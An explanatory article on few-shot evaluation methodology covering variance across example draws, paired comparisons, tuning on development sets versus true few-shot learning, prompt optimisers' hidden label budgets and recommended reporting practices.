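Increasing the number of draws from three to five halves the width of the interval, partly because the multiplier falls. Halving it again takes about four times as many draws. A single draw isn't enough to calculate an interval that accounts for variation from the choice of examples.

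On film reviews, UniFew's average accuracy was 78.6, with a standard deviation of 10.5 and a confidence interval of ±2.2. A researcher can be fairly sure that the average lies between about 76 and 81. But if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of users would get less than 68 or more than 89 from their own handful of examples.

Confusing standard deviations with confidence intervals can mislead readers. Bragg and colleagues caption one table as giving confidence intervals, but both rows for UniFew without meta-training give standard deviations, and only the two rows for the meta-trained version give confidence intervals. On film reviews, the table lists 78.6 ± 10.5 without meta-training and 89.4 ± 0.6 with it, which makes the meta-trained result look about 18 times more precise. The standard deviations are 10.5 and 2.8, so meta-training reduced the spread of scores by a factor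 of a little under four.

### Comparing two methods on the same draws

When two methods use the same draws, a researcher can remove the luck they share by subtracting one score from the other within each draw and analysing the differences. If the differences over $E$ draws have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the confidence interval is $\bar d \pm t \times s_d/\sqrt{E}$.

Results from Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, show how much this can help. They had a model answer questions about short videos, with one worked example in the prompt, and tested five different examples. They showed the model either four or eight frames from each video. These are its scores on MSVD-QA, one of their two datasets:

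| Draw | 4 frames | 8 frames | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.12 | 72.36 | −0.76 |
| 2 | 76.95 | 76.01 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 78.72 | 77.54 | −1.18 |
| 4 | 64.99 | 64.12 | −0.87 |
| 5 | 78.05 | 77.04 | −1.01 |
| Average | 74.37 | 73.41 | −0.95 |

The scores in each column range over more than 13 points, but the differences between the columns all lie between −0.76 and −1.18. Treating the columns as unrelated gives a difference of −0.95 ± 8.2, which is too uncertain to show whether the extra frames raised or lowered the score. Pairing the scores by example gives −0.95 ± 0.2. The extra frames lowered the score by about a point on these test questions, whichever example was in the prompt.

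Pairing helps this much only when the two methods' scores change with the examples in nearly the same way. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference is about a third of what it would be with separate draws. Two settings of one model may have a correlation close to 0.9, but a fine-tuned model and a prompted one may not. If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing makes a five-draw interval about 20 per cent wider, because the t multiplier is based on five differences instead of ten scores.

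It can't help at all in a comparison with a zero-shot prompt, whose score doesn't depend on the draw.

Bragg and colleagues recommend testing every method on the same episodes and publishing the result for each episode, so that later researchers can make paired comparisons without rerunning older methods. FLEX's software computes a checksum, a short code that two groups can compare to check whether their episodes are identical. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* found that, on image tasks, paired comparisons gave conclusive results more often than separate intervals did.

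### How FLEX arrived at 90 episodes

Earlier few-shot evaluations in NLP had used anything from one episode to 1,000, often with large test sets in the first case and small ones in the second. Bragg and colleagues wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between episodes and test items. They called their procedure Sample Size Design. It works as follows:

1. Measure what UniFew costs to run. Training took 95 to 98 seconds per few-shot episode, and each test item took roughly 0.07 seconds. (The paper prints the lower figure as 0.7, but that would not fit the budget.)
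2. Choose a budget, from 24 to 84 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics card), and a number of episodes, from 5 to 150. Work out how many test items per episode the budget allows.
3. Assume a true average accuracy. Give each simulated episode its own accuracy, drawn from a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points.
4. Mark each test item right or wrong at random according to the episode's accuracy.
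5. Calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval from the episode scores. Record its width and whether it contains the true average.
6. Repeat this 1,000 times for each true average from 30 to 95 per cent, in steps of 5.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true average, and it should be 95 per cent. With more than 60 episodes, coverage was within one percentage point of that target at every budget. With few episodes, the intervals were wide and missed the true average too often.

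The minimum of 60 depends partly on how Bragg and colleagues calculated the intervals. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the episode scores and measures how much their average varies. Five scores rarely show the full spread, so the interval is too narrow, with coverage of about 85 per cent by a rough calculation. The $t$ multiplier corrects for this when the scores follow a bell curve, but with five draws the corrected interval is ±6.2 points, which is usually too wide to be useful.

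The smallest budget that allowed more than 60 episodes at its best setting was 36 GPU-hours. Raising it to 48 narrowed the intervals by 13 per cent, but the next three increases narrowed them by only 9, 7 and 5 per cent. Bragg and colleagues therefore chose 48 GPU-hours for the whole benchmark, enough for 90 episodes per dataset with about 470 test items each. With 1,000 episodes per dataset, training alone would take about 320 hours.

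The simulation assumed too little spread between episodes. Without meta-training, UniFew's standard deviation was above 5 points on 11 of the 12 datasets. Its intervals ranged from ±0.7 to ±2.2, compared with the ±1.1 or so implied by the simulation's assumptions. Its average over all 12 datasets is more certain, at about ±0.5, if those datasets are treated as fixed.

The result also depends on the costs of a single model, as Bragg and colleagues acknowledge. If an episode costs $a$ seconds to train and each test item costs $b$ seconds, the number of items per episode that gives the narrowest interval for a fixed budget is

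$$n^* = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

At UniFew's speed, with an accuracy of 80 per cent and a spread of 5 points, this comes to about 210 items, fewer than half of FLEX's 470. Using 210 items and 113 episodes would narrow the interval by only about 4.5 per cent. The best division can be very different for other methods. A prompted model needs almost no training, so it should use many draws with few items each. A method that tries nine settings on every draw, as LM-BFF does, would need about 260 hours of training at UniFew's speed for FLEX's 90 episodes on every dataset. Bragg and colleagues planned to collect compute requirements from other teams' leaderboard entries.

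### Early findings on order and seeds

Researchers knew before FLEX appeared that the order of the examples in a prompt could matter. Ahmad and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lu and others in which order alone changed accuracy by up to 30 points. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) still lists order among the superficial features that affect few-shot accuracy. The effect was smaller in the bank-query experiments by Upasani and colleagues, where shuffling the examples changed scores by two or three points.

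Fine-tuning has a similar problem, because the seed can also determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Schick and Schütze average out some of this effect by training three copies of the model for each pattern. A study that trains once per draw cannot separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the examples drawn. Separating them takes several training runs on each draw, which multiplies the compute required, so many benchmarks report one figure for both.

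### Evidence from 2026

Among these recent studies, the choice of example had the largest effect on NExT-QA, Ahmad and colleagues' other dataset. Their system scored 55.1 without any examples. With one example, it scored between 53.1 and 71.2 depending on which of five they used, a range of 18 points. The first example they tried happened to be the best and raised the score by 16.1 points, while the average gain over all five was 5.9.

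The standard deviation of the five scores was 6.8, so the interval around the average gain runs from −2.6 to 14.3. If a single example made no difference on average, an average gain or loss at least this large would occur about 13 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an example helps or rule out a substantial benefit. A study would need about 13 draws for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 5.9 points.

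These scores come from a second language model, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The judge saw the same examples as the model that answered, so some of the 18-point range may come from a more lenient judge instead of better answers. The judge's agreement with human raters was only fair.

In the experiments with four examples in total, the conclusion can change depending on whether one unusual set is included. Ahmad and colleagues report that four of the five sets scored between 53.6 and 57.9 on NExT-QA, with a standard deviation of 2.0. They left out the fifth, which scored 82.2. Three of its four examples showed the judge accepting an answer, and on a sample checked by people, the judge accepted 86 per cent of answers while the human raters accepted 56.5 per cent. That is a good reason not to treat 82.2 as real performance, but including the set raises the standard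 deviation to 11.8, higher than with one example. Anyone who drew such a set and didn't check the judge would have reported the inflated score.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find errors in translations and tested one, two, four and eight examples in total, with five draws of each. The number of examples changed the average scores only modestly. It mainly affected the variation between draws, which was noticeably larger with one example than with two or more, so they used two from then on.

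Their examples came from a small pool that several professional linguists had annotated and discussed until they agreed. Draws from such a pool may differ less than draws from ordinary data. The choice of pool also affected the results. With examples adapted from a public translation competition, the model's F1 score for finding errors averaged 37.0, compared with 39.3 with no examples. An interval based on draws from one pool doesn't account for differences between pools.

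*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested how well language models decide which parts of a software design correspond to which requirements. It used five random draws of examples and ran each five times, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the draw from the randomness of the model's answers. However, it reports only a combined "variance" of 0.03 to 0.08, presumably the spread of a score that runs from 0 to 1. Some draws clearly beat the zero-shot prompt and others did worse, so a study with one draw could have concluded either that examples help or that they hurt.

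In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) redrew the examples the most times, using 128 sets for each dataset and each number of examples. Their method classifies a row of a table by comparing it with a few labelled rows. They objected to an earlier evaluation that had picked the best examples for a task and reused them for every question, arguing that a user would not know which examples were best.

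However, each of their 128 draws was tested on only one row. This is efficient for estimating an average, but each dataset's score is still based on only 128 answers. At 55 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 4.4 points for one dataset and 1.3 for the average of the 11 datasets in one of their two benchmarks. With four examples in total, the two best practical models on that benchmark averaged 54.1 and 53.1, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

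Researchers also cannot measure how much the draw matters if they test each draw on only one item. A method that is right 55 per cent of the time with every draw produces the same mix of right and wrong answers as one that is always right with 55 per cent of draws and always wrong with the rest. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test each draw on at least two items.

### Where the draw matters less

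UniFew became much steadier when it had more examples. These are its standard deviations, without meta-training, on the five datasets that Bragg and colleagues also tested with 16 examples per class:

| Dataset | 1–5 per class | 16 per class |
|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| MR (film reviews) | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 9.9 | 5.4 |
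| TREC (question types) | 7.7 | 0.3 |

FLEX's varying numbers of examples and smaller test sets also affect the figures for one to five examples, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The figures for 16 examples are imprecise because they come from few draws. Even so, the drop is large on four of the five datasets. On Subj, a single draw would still be unreliable.

Meta-training on related tasks also reduces the variation. After meta-training on other review datasets, UniFew's standard deviation with one to five examples per class fell to 2.5 on product reviews and 2.8 on film reviews. It stayed at 10.6 on Subj, a kind of task not included in the meta-training.

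Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*, found that scores varied little between draws of examples, whatever the number drawn. They used between one and 50 examples per class to adapt a model that detects abusive speech in ten languages. The standard deviation of macro F1 over five draws averaged about one point, with no clear decline as examples were added. This is probably because the drawn examples only adjusted how the model represented sound. The classifier that made the final decision always trained on the full set of labelled recordings, so the setting was only partly few-shot.

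A single draw of examples was enough to produce a false claim. In an earlier analysis, one draw of five examples per class scored 83.65 for Punjabi, just above the 83.40 of a fully supervised system. The average over five draws was 82.2, and Sankaran and colleagues withdrew the claim.

Rerunning a test on the same examples reduces uncertainty only so far. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reran language models on reasoning problems and found that the typical 95 per cent interval was about five points wide after three runs, two to three after ten, and just under two after 30. In code evaluation, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by only about 14 per cent for the median model. About 80 per cent of the problems had the same outcome on all five runs, so most of the uncertainty came from which problems were in the test. In that situation, a designer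 would gain more from adding problems than from adding runs.

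## Whether methods may be tuned on extra labelled data

Researchers must still choose settings for a method that learns from 32 examples. A fine-tuned model needs a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and a stopping point, and a prompted model needs a prompt wording. Researchers can compare options on a development set of extra labelled examples, or use no labels beyond the 32. This choice can change a score by several points, about as much as a lucky or unlucky draw of examples.

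### The case for a development set

A development set lets researchers tune a method and see how well it can perform. Without one, they have to fix the settings in advance, and an arbitrary choice may suit one method and make another perform badly. Suppose method A works well only at a learning rate of 0.00001 and method B only at 0.0001. A benchmark that prescribes either rate for both will favour whichever method works at that rate, and readers will learn little about either one.

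Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for prompts in *Optimization before Evaluation*. They ranked five language models on eight tasks, first with one standard prompt for all the models and then with instructions that a program had optimised for each model separately. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed, averaged 0.23. Without ties, this means that roughly six of the ten pairs of models kept their order and four swapped. On a set of school arithmetic problems, a different model came first after optimisation.

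Some of those swaps may be noise, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once and models with nearly equal scores change places easily. All five models date from 2024, but newer models can change places too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 on chess puzzles before prompt optimisation and above both afterwards.

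These comparisons are useful to a company that plans to optimise its prompts and has enough labelled data to do so. When Sadjoli and colleagues optimised both the instructions and the examples in the prompt, they allowed up to 200 training and 300 validation examples per task, so someone with only 32 labelled examples could not have used this procedure.

### The objection, and three kinds of few-shot learning

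Perez and colleagues object that anyone with hundreds of spare labels isn't in a few-shot situation. Besides tuned and true few-shot learning, they describe a third setting, multi-distribution few-shot learning. Researchers had been calling all three by the same name:

| Setting | Labels for learning the task | Labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-distribution few-shot learning | A few from the task | Many from other tasks |
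| Tuned few-shot learning | A few from the task | A large development set from the same task |
| True few-shot learning | A few from the task | The same few |

FLEX's leaderboard for meta-trained models belongs in the first row, since those models are trained on other labelled tasks. Perez and colleagues argue that results from different rows are not directly comparable, although earlier papers compared them.

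The same problem affects scores that supposedly need no labels. OpenAI's image classifier CLIP had high zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but Perez and colleagues noticed from its published code that the developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled photographs.

Perez and colleagues also questioned papers that reported no development set, some of which described setting the learning rate and similar values by an educated guess. They doubted that anyone could have designed such elaborate methods without checking them on labelled data at some point.

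### Choosing a prompt with five examples

The objection would matter little if true few-shot learning worked well, because researchers could then drop the development set and get nearly the same scores. Perez and colleagues tested this with two ways of choosing settings from the training examples alone. Both divide the examples into $K$ parts, $F_1$ to $F_K$. Let $\mathcal{L}(A(S); F_k)$ be the loss of method $A$ on part $F_k$ after learning from the examples $S$ (lower is better).

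Cross-validation scores each part after learning from all the others:

$$\text{CV}(A) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(A(F_{\neq k});\,F_k\big)$$

Minimum description length scores each part after learning only from the parts before it:

$$\text{MDL}(A) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(A(F_1,\dots,F_{k-1});\,F_k\big)$$

The name comes from data compression. If a sender and a receiver both have the texts and the same model, the better the model predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit them. The total loss measures the length of that message, and a method that compresses the labels well has probably found a real pattern in them.

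With five examples and one example per part, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Accuracy would be too coarse, since five examples allow only six possible scores and many prompts would tie. Suppose that two prompts, A and B, lead to these probabilities:

| Example scored | A, other four in the prompt | B, other four in the prompt | A, earlier ones only | B, earlier ones only |
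|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average loss | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Cross-validation (the first two columns of probabilities) picks prompt A, and minimum description length picks prompt B. B does at least as well as A on the first four examples but badly on the fifth. A may be the safer choice if the fifth example is typical, but B is better if it is unusual or mislabelled, and five examples are too few to tell which is the case.

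### How the chosen prompts performed

Perez and colleagues ran this procedure on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge in which a language model completes sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They used 41 relations, such as "born in", with an average of 12 prompts for each. Some prompts were written by hand, and others were paraphrased automatically or mined from Wikipedia. They tested nine models, from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because the order of the examples matters, they averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples, and they repeated everything with five training sets.

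Both criteria did slightly better than picking a prompt at random. The chosen prompts closed 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, but their accuracy was still 5 to 7 points below the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random pick.

Choosing a prompt by cross-validation is also riskier than the average result suggests. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56 per cent of the time, and in about 27 per cent of cases, choosing this way lowered accuracy by around 13 points. Perez and colleagues tried favouring prompts whose cross-validation loss varied little between orderings, but this made no real difference.

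Neither criterion became consistently better at choosing prompts as the number of labelled examples rose to 40, in tests on all but the two largest GPT-3 models. Extra computation also soon stopped helping. Results were similar on three SuperGLUE tasks with only three or four candidate prompts each, so having many prompts to choose from was not the only cause.

### ADAPET without its development set

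Perez and colleagues then examined fine-tuning, using ADAPET, the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE at the time. ADAPET trains the ALBERT model to judge whether each possible label is right, and also to fill in hidden words of the text when given the label. Its developers had used the benchmark's validation examples to decide when to stop training and what share of the words to hide.

With four options for each of these settings, there are 16 combinations. Perez and colleagues chose among them using only 32 training examples, and repeated the test on four training sets, one of which was FewGLUE. The table gives averages over the eight SuperGLUE tasks, all measured on the validation sets:

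| Method | Average score | Standard deviation over four training sets |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPET, best settings on the validation set | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| ADAPET, settings picked at random | 73.9 | 1.2 |
| ADAPET, minimum description length | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| ADAPET, cross-validation | 73.0 | 2.1 |
| ADAPET, worst settings | 69.4 | 1.5 |
| PET, as published | 74.1 | – |

Without the development set, ADAPET scores about four points lower and loses its lead over the older PET. Perez and colleagues conclude that validation examples can create a false appearance of progress. The evidence doesn't show that ADAPET is worse than PET, though. ADAPET's score of 73.0 is based on four training sets, and its 95 per cent interval of about 69.7 to 76.3 includes PET's 74.1, which comes from a single training set.

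Cross-validation also did no better than a random pick. A preliminary test suggested that cross-validation would need more than 2,000 to 3,000 labels to beat the average setting on one task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On BoolQ, 9,000 labels were not enough. One reason may be that ADAPET retrains from scratch once the settings are fixed, and two fine-tuning runs with identical settings can score quite differently.

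### Why the best score on held-out data is too high

The top row of that table, like the "best prompt" on LAMA, exaggerates what tuning can achieve. The same examples were used to pick the winner and to score it, so its score is partly due to luck.

Suppose that $m$ settings are equally good, with a true accuracy of $\mu$, and that each measured accuracy has a standard error of $s$. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected score of the apparent winner is roughly

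$$\mu + c_m\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 settings and 1.77 for 16.

On LAMA, Perez and colleagues scored each prompt on 120 test questions per relation, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points at 50 per cent accuracy. If 12 prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be 7.4 points above the prompt's true accuracy. The prompts shared their test questions, so the real figure must be lower, but it would still be 3.3 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Averaging over 41 relations doesn't remove this error, because picking the highest score inflates the result for every relation. The error is smaller when some prompts are really better than others, because chance then affects only the choice between prompts of similar accuracy.

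Part of the shortfall of 5 to 7 points may therefore be due to luck. If so, cross-validation closed somewhat more than 20 to 40 per cent of the real gap. Luck may also account for part of the gap for ADAPET. On COPA, a SuperGLUE task with only 100 validation questions, the best settings scored 84.8 and the average ones 81.1. That 3.7-point difference is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is 3.9 points.

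Tuning on a development set that is separate from the test set avoids this inflation. The score is then a fair estimate of the performance someone with the extra labels can expect, but it is still too high for someone without them.

### Combining prompts instead of choosing one

Schick and Schütze replied to Perez and colleagues later in 2021. They accepted that a handful of examples isn't enough to identify the best prompt, but argued that finding it is unnecessary. PET combines several fill-in-the-gap prompts, so a poor one does limited harm.

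They tested this on three datasets, in which the system sorts news articles, restaurant and shop reviews, and questions from a website. They avoided GLUE and SuperGLUE, which they considered very unlike real applications. For each dataset they drew five training sets of 10 examples and five of 100, with roughly equal numbers per class, plus 1,000 unlabelled texts each time. They wrote 23 patterns for each dataset, in four groups:

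- patterns that add nothing but the gap;
- patterns that add only punctuation;
- patterns that add a short prompt, usually of no more than three words;
- patterns that ask a question and leave a gap for the answer.

The groups ranked in this order, from worst to best, on every dataset and at both training set sizes. PET beat the average pattern by a wide margin and also beat the best single pattern.

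Schick and Schütze then tested whether bad patterns would make PET fail. They started with three good patterns and added useless ones made of random words and randomly assigned label names. PET's accuracy hardly changed, even when more than half of the patterns were useless. They also reduced the number of good patterns and found that four gave nearly the same accuracy as all 23. Writing four patterns takes a few minutes, so the method is practical.

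Of the other settings, the learning rate had the largest effect on PET's accuracy, but two commonly used values worked best on all three datasets. Accuracy was fairly stable across a wide range of batch sizes and training lengths. Schick and Schütze also restarted any training run in which the final model got less than half of the training examples right or gave the same answer for every text, which requires no extra labels.

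### How far the reply succeeds

The default settings are a weak point because Schick and Schütze took most of them, along with the words that stand for the labels, from their earlier work on PET, which they had developed partly on these same three datasets. Perez and colleagues had warned against this, because settings that suit a benchmark may carry information from labels that earlier researchers used. The advice to write roughly four question-style patterns is also based on experiments with large labelled test sets.

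By the strict definition, then, PET's results are closer to multi-distribution than to true few-shot learning. This hardly matters to a user, who can follow advice developed on old datasets without labelling extra data, as long as the advice carries over to new tasks. RAFT is a better test of whether it does, because its tasks were new to PET and its test labels were hidden. PET averaged 69.6 on RAFT, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3.

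The comparison between PET and the best single pattern is uneven because PET's final classifier learns from 1,000 unlabelled texts, while the single-pattern models learn only from the labelled examples. Even with one pattern, PET did much better than the average single-pattern model, so some of its advantage comes from training on unlabelled texts and not from combining patterns. A fairer test would add this training step to the best single pattern.

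Users who have no unlabelled texts can apparently generate them. Schick and Schütze had GPT-2 write 10,000 or 30,000 artificial texts, each time showing it one or two training texts without their labels. With these artificial texts, PET's accuracy stayed within one point of its accuracy with real ones.

Both sides can be right, because they tested different things. Perez and colleagues showed that methods that depend on finding one good setting do worse without a development set. Schick and Schütze showed that one method can be built to depend less on that search, but this doesn't validate the published scores of methods that do depend on it.

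### How prompt optimisers use labels

Automatic prompt optimisation has revived the dispute. An optimiser starts from a simple prompt, has a language model propose changes, and keeps the versions that score best on labelled examples. These examples often don't appear in the final prompt, so the result can look like zero-shot prompting even though it took hundreds of labels to produce.

GEPA is one of the best-known optimisers. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that works roughly as follows:

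1. Take a prompt from the current pool and run it on three training examples.
2. Give a language model the outputs, the scores and any feedback, and have it rewrite the prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on the same three examples. If it does better, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
4. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

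For three of their six benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training and 300 validation examples. The smallest number of labelled examples was 90, for a set of competition mathematics problems. They measure efficiency in rollouts, each of which is one run of the system on one example. Their method, GEPA, needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than a reinforcement learning method that used 24,000. Both methods drew on the same data, so GEPA saved computing but not labels.

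Most of GEPA's rollouts go to validation. Agrawal and colleagues also report counts without validation rollouts, which show that GEPA reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 training rollouts. The lowest count, 79, is smaller than the number of labels on any of the six benchmarks, so treating rollouts as labels would underestimate how many labels the method needs.

Later papers count in the same way. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts the number of validation runs from 30 to 20. With 300 validation examples, this reduces evaluations from 9,000 to 6,000, but a user would still have to label all 300.

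Validation labels help mainly by letting the optimiser choose among several new prompts. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which selecting from five candidates at each step gave significantly better results than accepting every change without validation. Checking a single candidate, and rejecting it if it was worse, gave no significant improvement. But the more candidates an optimiser compares, the more luck inflates the winner's validation score.

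### Whether the gains hold on new data

With a few hundred labels, gains from tuning often carry over to separate test data. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six separate test sets from 53.0 to 65.2. Gains can also carry over when the validation set is much smaller. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a prompt search that used 24 validation tasks. On 500 test tasks about different topics, the optimised prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks but far too large to be due to chance.

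In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report that over 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation examples and by 5.2 on the test examples, so about a third of the apparent gain was lost. Three of the 12 runs that improved validation accuracy lowered test accuracy. In one of these, on whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law, the new prompt got three more of the 25 validation examples right and one fewer of the 49 test examples. The optimiser also used the validation examples as feedback, so luck in selecting the prompt may not be the only cause of the difference.

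The optimiser reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on the test examples when it received them as feedback, compared with 73.4 per cent when it could not see them. A high score on examples that guided the search is therefore almost useless for predicting accuracy on new examples.

Very small development sets can also fail to separate good prompts from bad ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracies differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. A gap of that size is unsurprising, since 16 out of 24 has a standard error of almost 10 points. *MAGE* (2026), which presents a competitor to the optimiser GEPA, reports a much worse failure. With 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0 per cent, while the prompt it started from scored 62.4. The test had only 50 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that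 large.

Selection can also happen after the search, when researchers run several optimised prompts on the test set and report the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using 11 open models and multiple-choice questions on mathematics and law. The highest scores were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of this gap is the real advantage of a good prompt over a typical one, so the gap overstates the error caused by selection. This is because the reference value weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally. A prompt that scores 35 per cent gets only about 5 per cent more weight than one that scores 30 per cent.

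Zhang and colleagues also picked the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The highest score on all the questions was 0.7 to 0.9 points above this average for every subject and search method they used. This gap is a fair estimate of how much luck raises a best score here, and it is large enough to decide a close comparison.

The effect grows when the score is noisier. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, 25 from optimisers and 11 made by small manual edits. It scored each prompt by its lowest accuracy across eight groups of comments. To find out what luck alone would produce, the study resampled the test comments 4,000 times, shifted each prompt's results so that its average gain was zero, and recorded the largest of the 36 gains each time. These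 largest gains averaged 2.7 points. The best prompt had actually gained only 1.9 points, so there was no evidence that it was better than the original. On an inference dataset, however, the best gain was larger than luck would explain.

A prompt may also stop working when the model changes. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B on the group it had originally handled worst. None of them helped on two other models, and two made at least one of those models significantly worse. Prompts that GEPA optimised for the small model Qwen3 8B transferred better, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither is conclusive, but anyone who switches models should recheck an optimised prompt on labelled data.

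### What else the labels could have done

Perez and colleagues had asked for tuned methods to face ordinary training on the same total number of labels. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, ran a comparison close to that. They started with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer and needs no training. On 13 classification and scoring tasks where Jev did worse than a published specialised system, they measured how much of the gap each approach closed:

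| Approach | Labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, with its probabilities adjusted | 400 | 23% |
| Jev, with optimised questions | 500, plus a validation set | 72% |
| RoBERTa or DeBERTa, usually fine-tuned | The same | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | The same | 97% |

The validation sets held 376 to 1,000 examples, so the total was 876 to 1,500 labels. Šuppa and Kopčan state this total, so readers can easily see that the comparison is not few-shot. With that many labels, fine-tuning a large open model was the most accurate option. Some of Qwen3.8-27B's lead could come from its being a different model from Jev, but when Qwen3.8-27B answered the optimised questions, it closed only 65 per cent of the gap, measured from its own starting score. The validation examples were used only to choose between versions, and training on them as well might have improved fine-tuning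 further.

They also admit that they looked at test results while developing their search on eight of the 13 tasks. To check for overfitting, they ran the finished search on five more tasks, selected by a fixed rule. The median was again 72 per cent, although individual results ranged from 33 to 106. Optimised questions also have practical advantages, since a search cost a median of $1.66, took 11 minutes and required no graphics card.

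### How to report the label budget

A single number of shots can't describe methods that use labels in such different ways. The table below separates the examples that a method learns from and those used to choose between versions of it:

| Method and task | To learn from | To choose with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET on a RAFT task | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser on hearsay | 25 | 25 | 50 |
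| LM-BFF with two classes | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| GEPA on competition mathematics | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| GEPA on questions that need several documents | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Optimised questions for Jev | 500 | 376–1,000 | 876–1,500 |

Perez and colleagues proposed several reporting rules in 2021, and the later evidence suggests a few more:

- **Count every label that affected a decision.** This includes labels used to word a prompt, stop training, adjust probabilities or design the method itself.
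- **Report labels and evaluations separately.** One labelled example can serve in thousands of evaluations. The first number tells users how much they must label, and the second how much computing they need.
- **List every setting and prompt tried, and the rule for choosing between them.** A reader needs the number of candidates to judge how much of the winning score may be luck.
- **Decide on the method before using the test set, and state how many times the test set was scored.** Ideally the answer is once.
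- **Say where the default settings came from.** If earlier researchers tuned them on the same benchmark, choose them again using only the few examples.
- **Report unlabelled and artificial texts.** They cost less than labels, but not every user has them.
- **Fix the size of the development set in advance.** The main comparison in *FLARE* (2026) gives each optimiser its best result over several validation-set sizes. The paper also prints the results for the separate sizes, which are more useful to someone who can label only one set.
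- **Include a baseline that trains on the whole budget.** If a method uses 32 examples for learning and 300 for choosing a prompt, its natural rival is a model fine-tuned on 332.

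## How to tune within the few labelled examples

A user with 64 labelled examples can still tune a method, as long as the development examples come from those 64. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) bases its evaluation procedure on this rule, which is a middle position in the dispute over development data.

Zheng and colleagues rejected fixed settings after a test with PET, the method that turns classification into filling a gap. They moved PET from ALBERT to DeBERTa, a stronger language model, and kept the settings that Schick and Schütze had used. On the inference task RTE, accuracy averaged 67.4 per cent over five patterns. Other learning rates and training lengths raised the average to 70.4, but this is probably a best case, because Zheng and colleagues chose the values by hand and seem to have judged them by test accuracy. The choice of pattern mattered far more. With the old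 settings, accuracy ranged from 61.1 per cent for the worst pattern to 80.3 for the best, and a user needs some labelled examples to find out which patterns work well.

### Splitting the labels

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled examples into a training part and a development part, and do this $K$ times.
2. For every candidate setting, train a model on each training part, score it on the matching development part, and average the $K$ scores.
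3. Choose the setting with the best average.
4. To evaluate a method, run the $K$ models already trained with that setting on the test set, and report the mean and standard deviation. To build a system for use, train again on all the labelled examples with the chosen setting.

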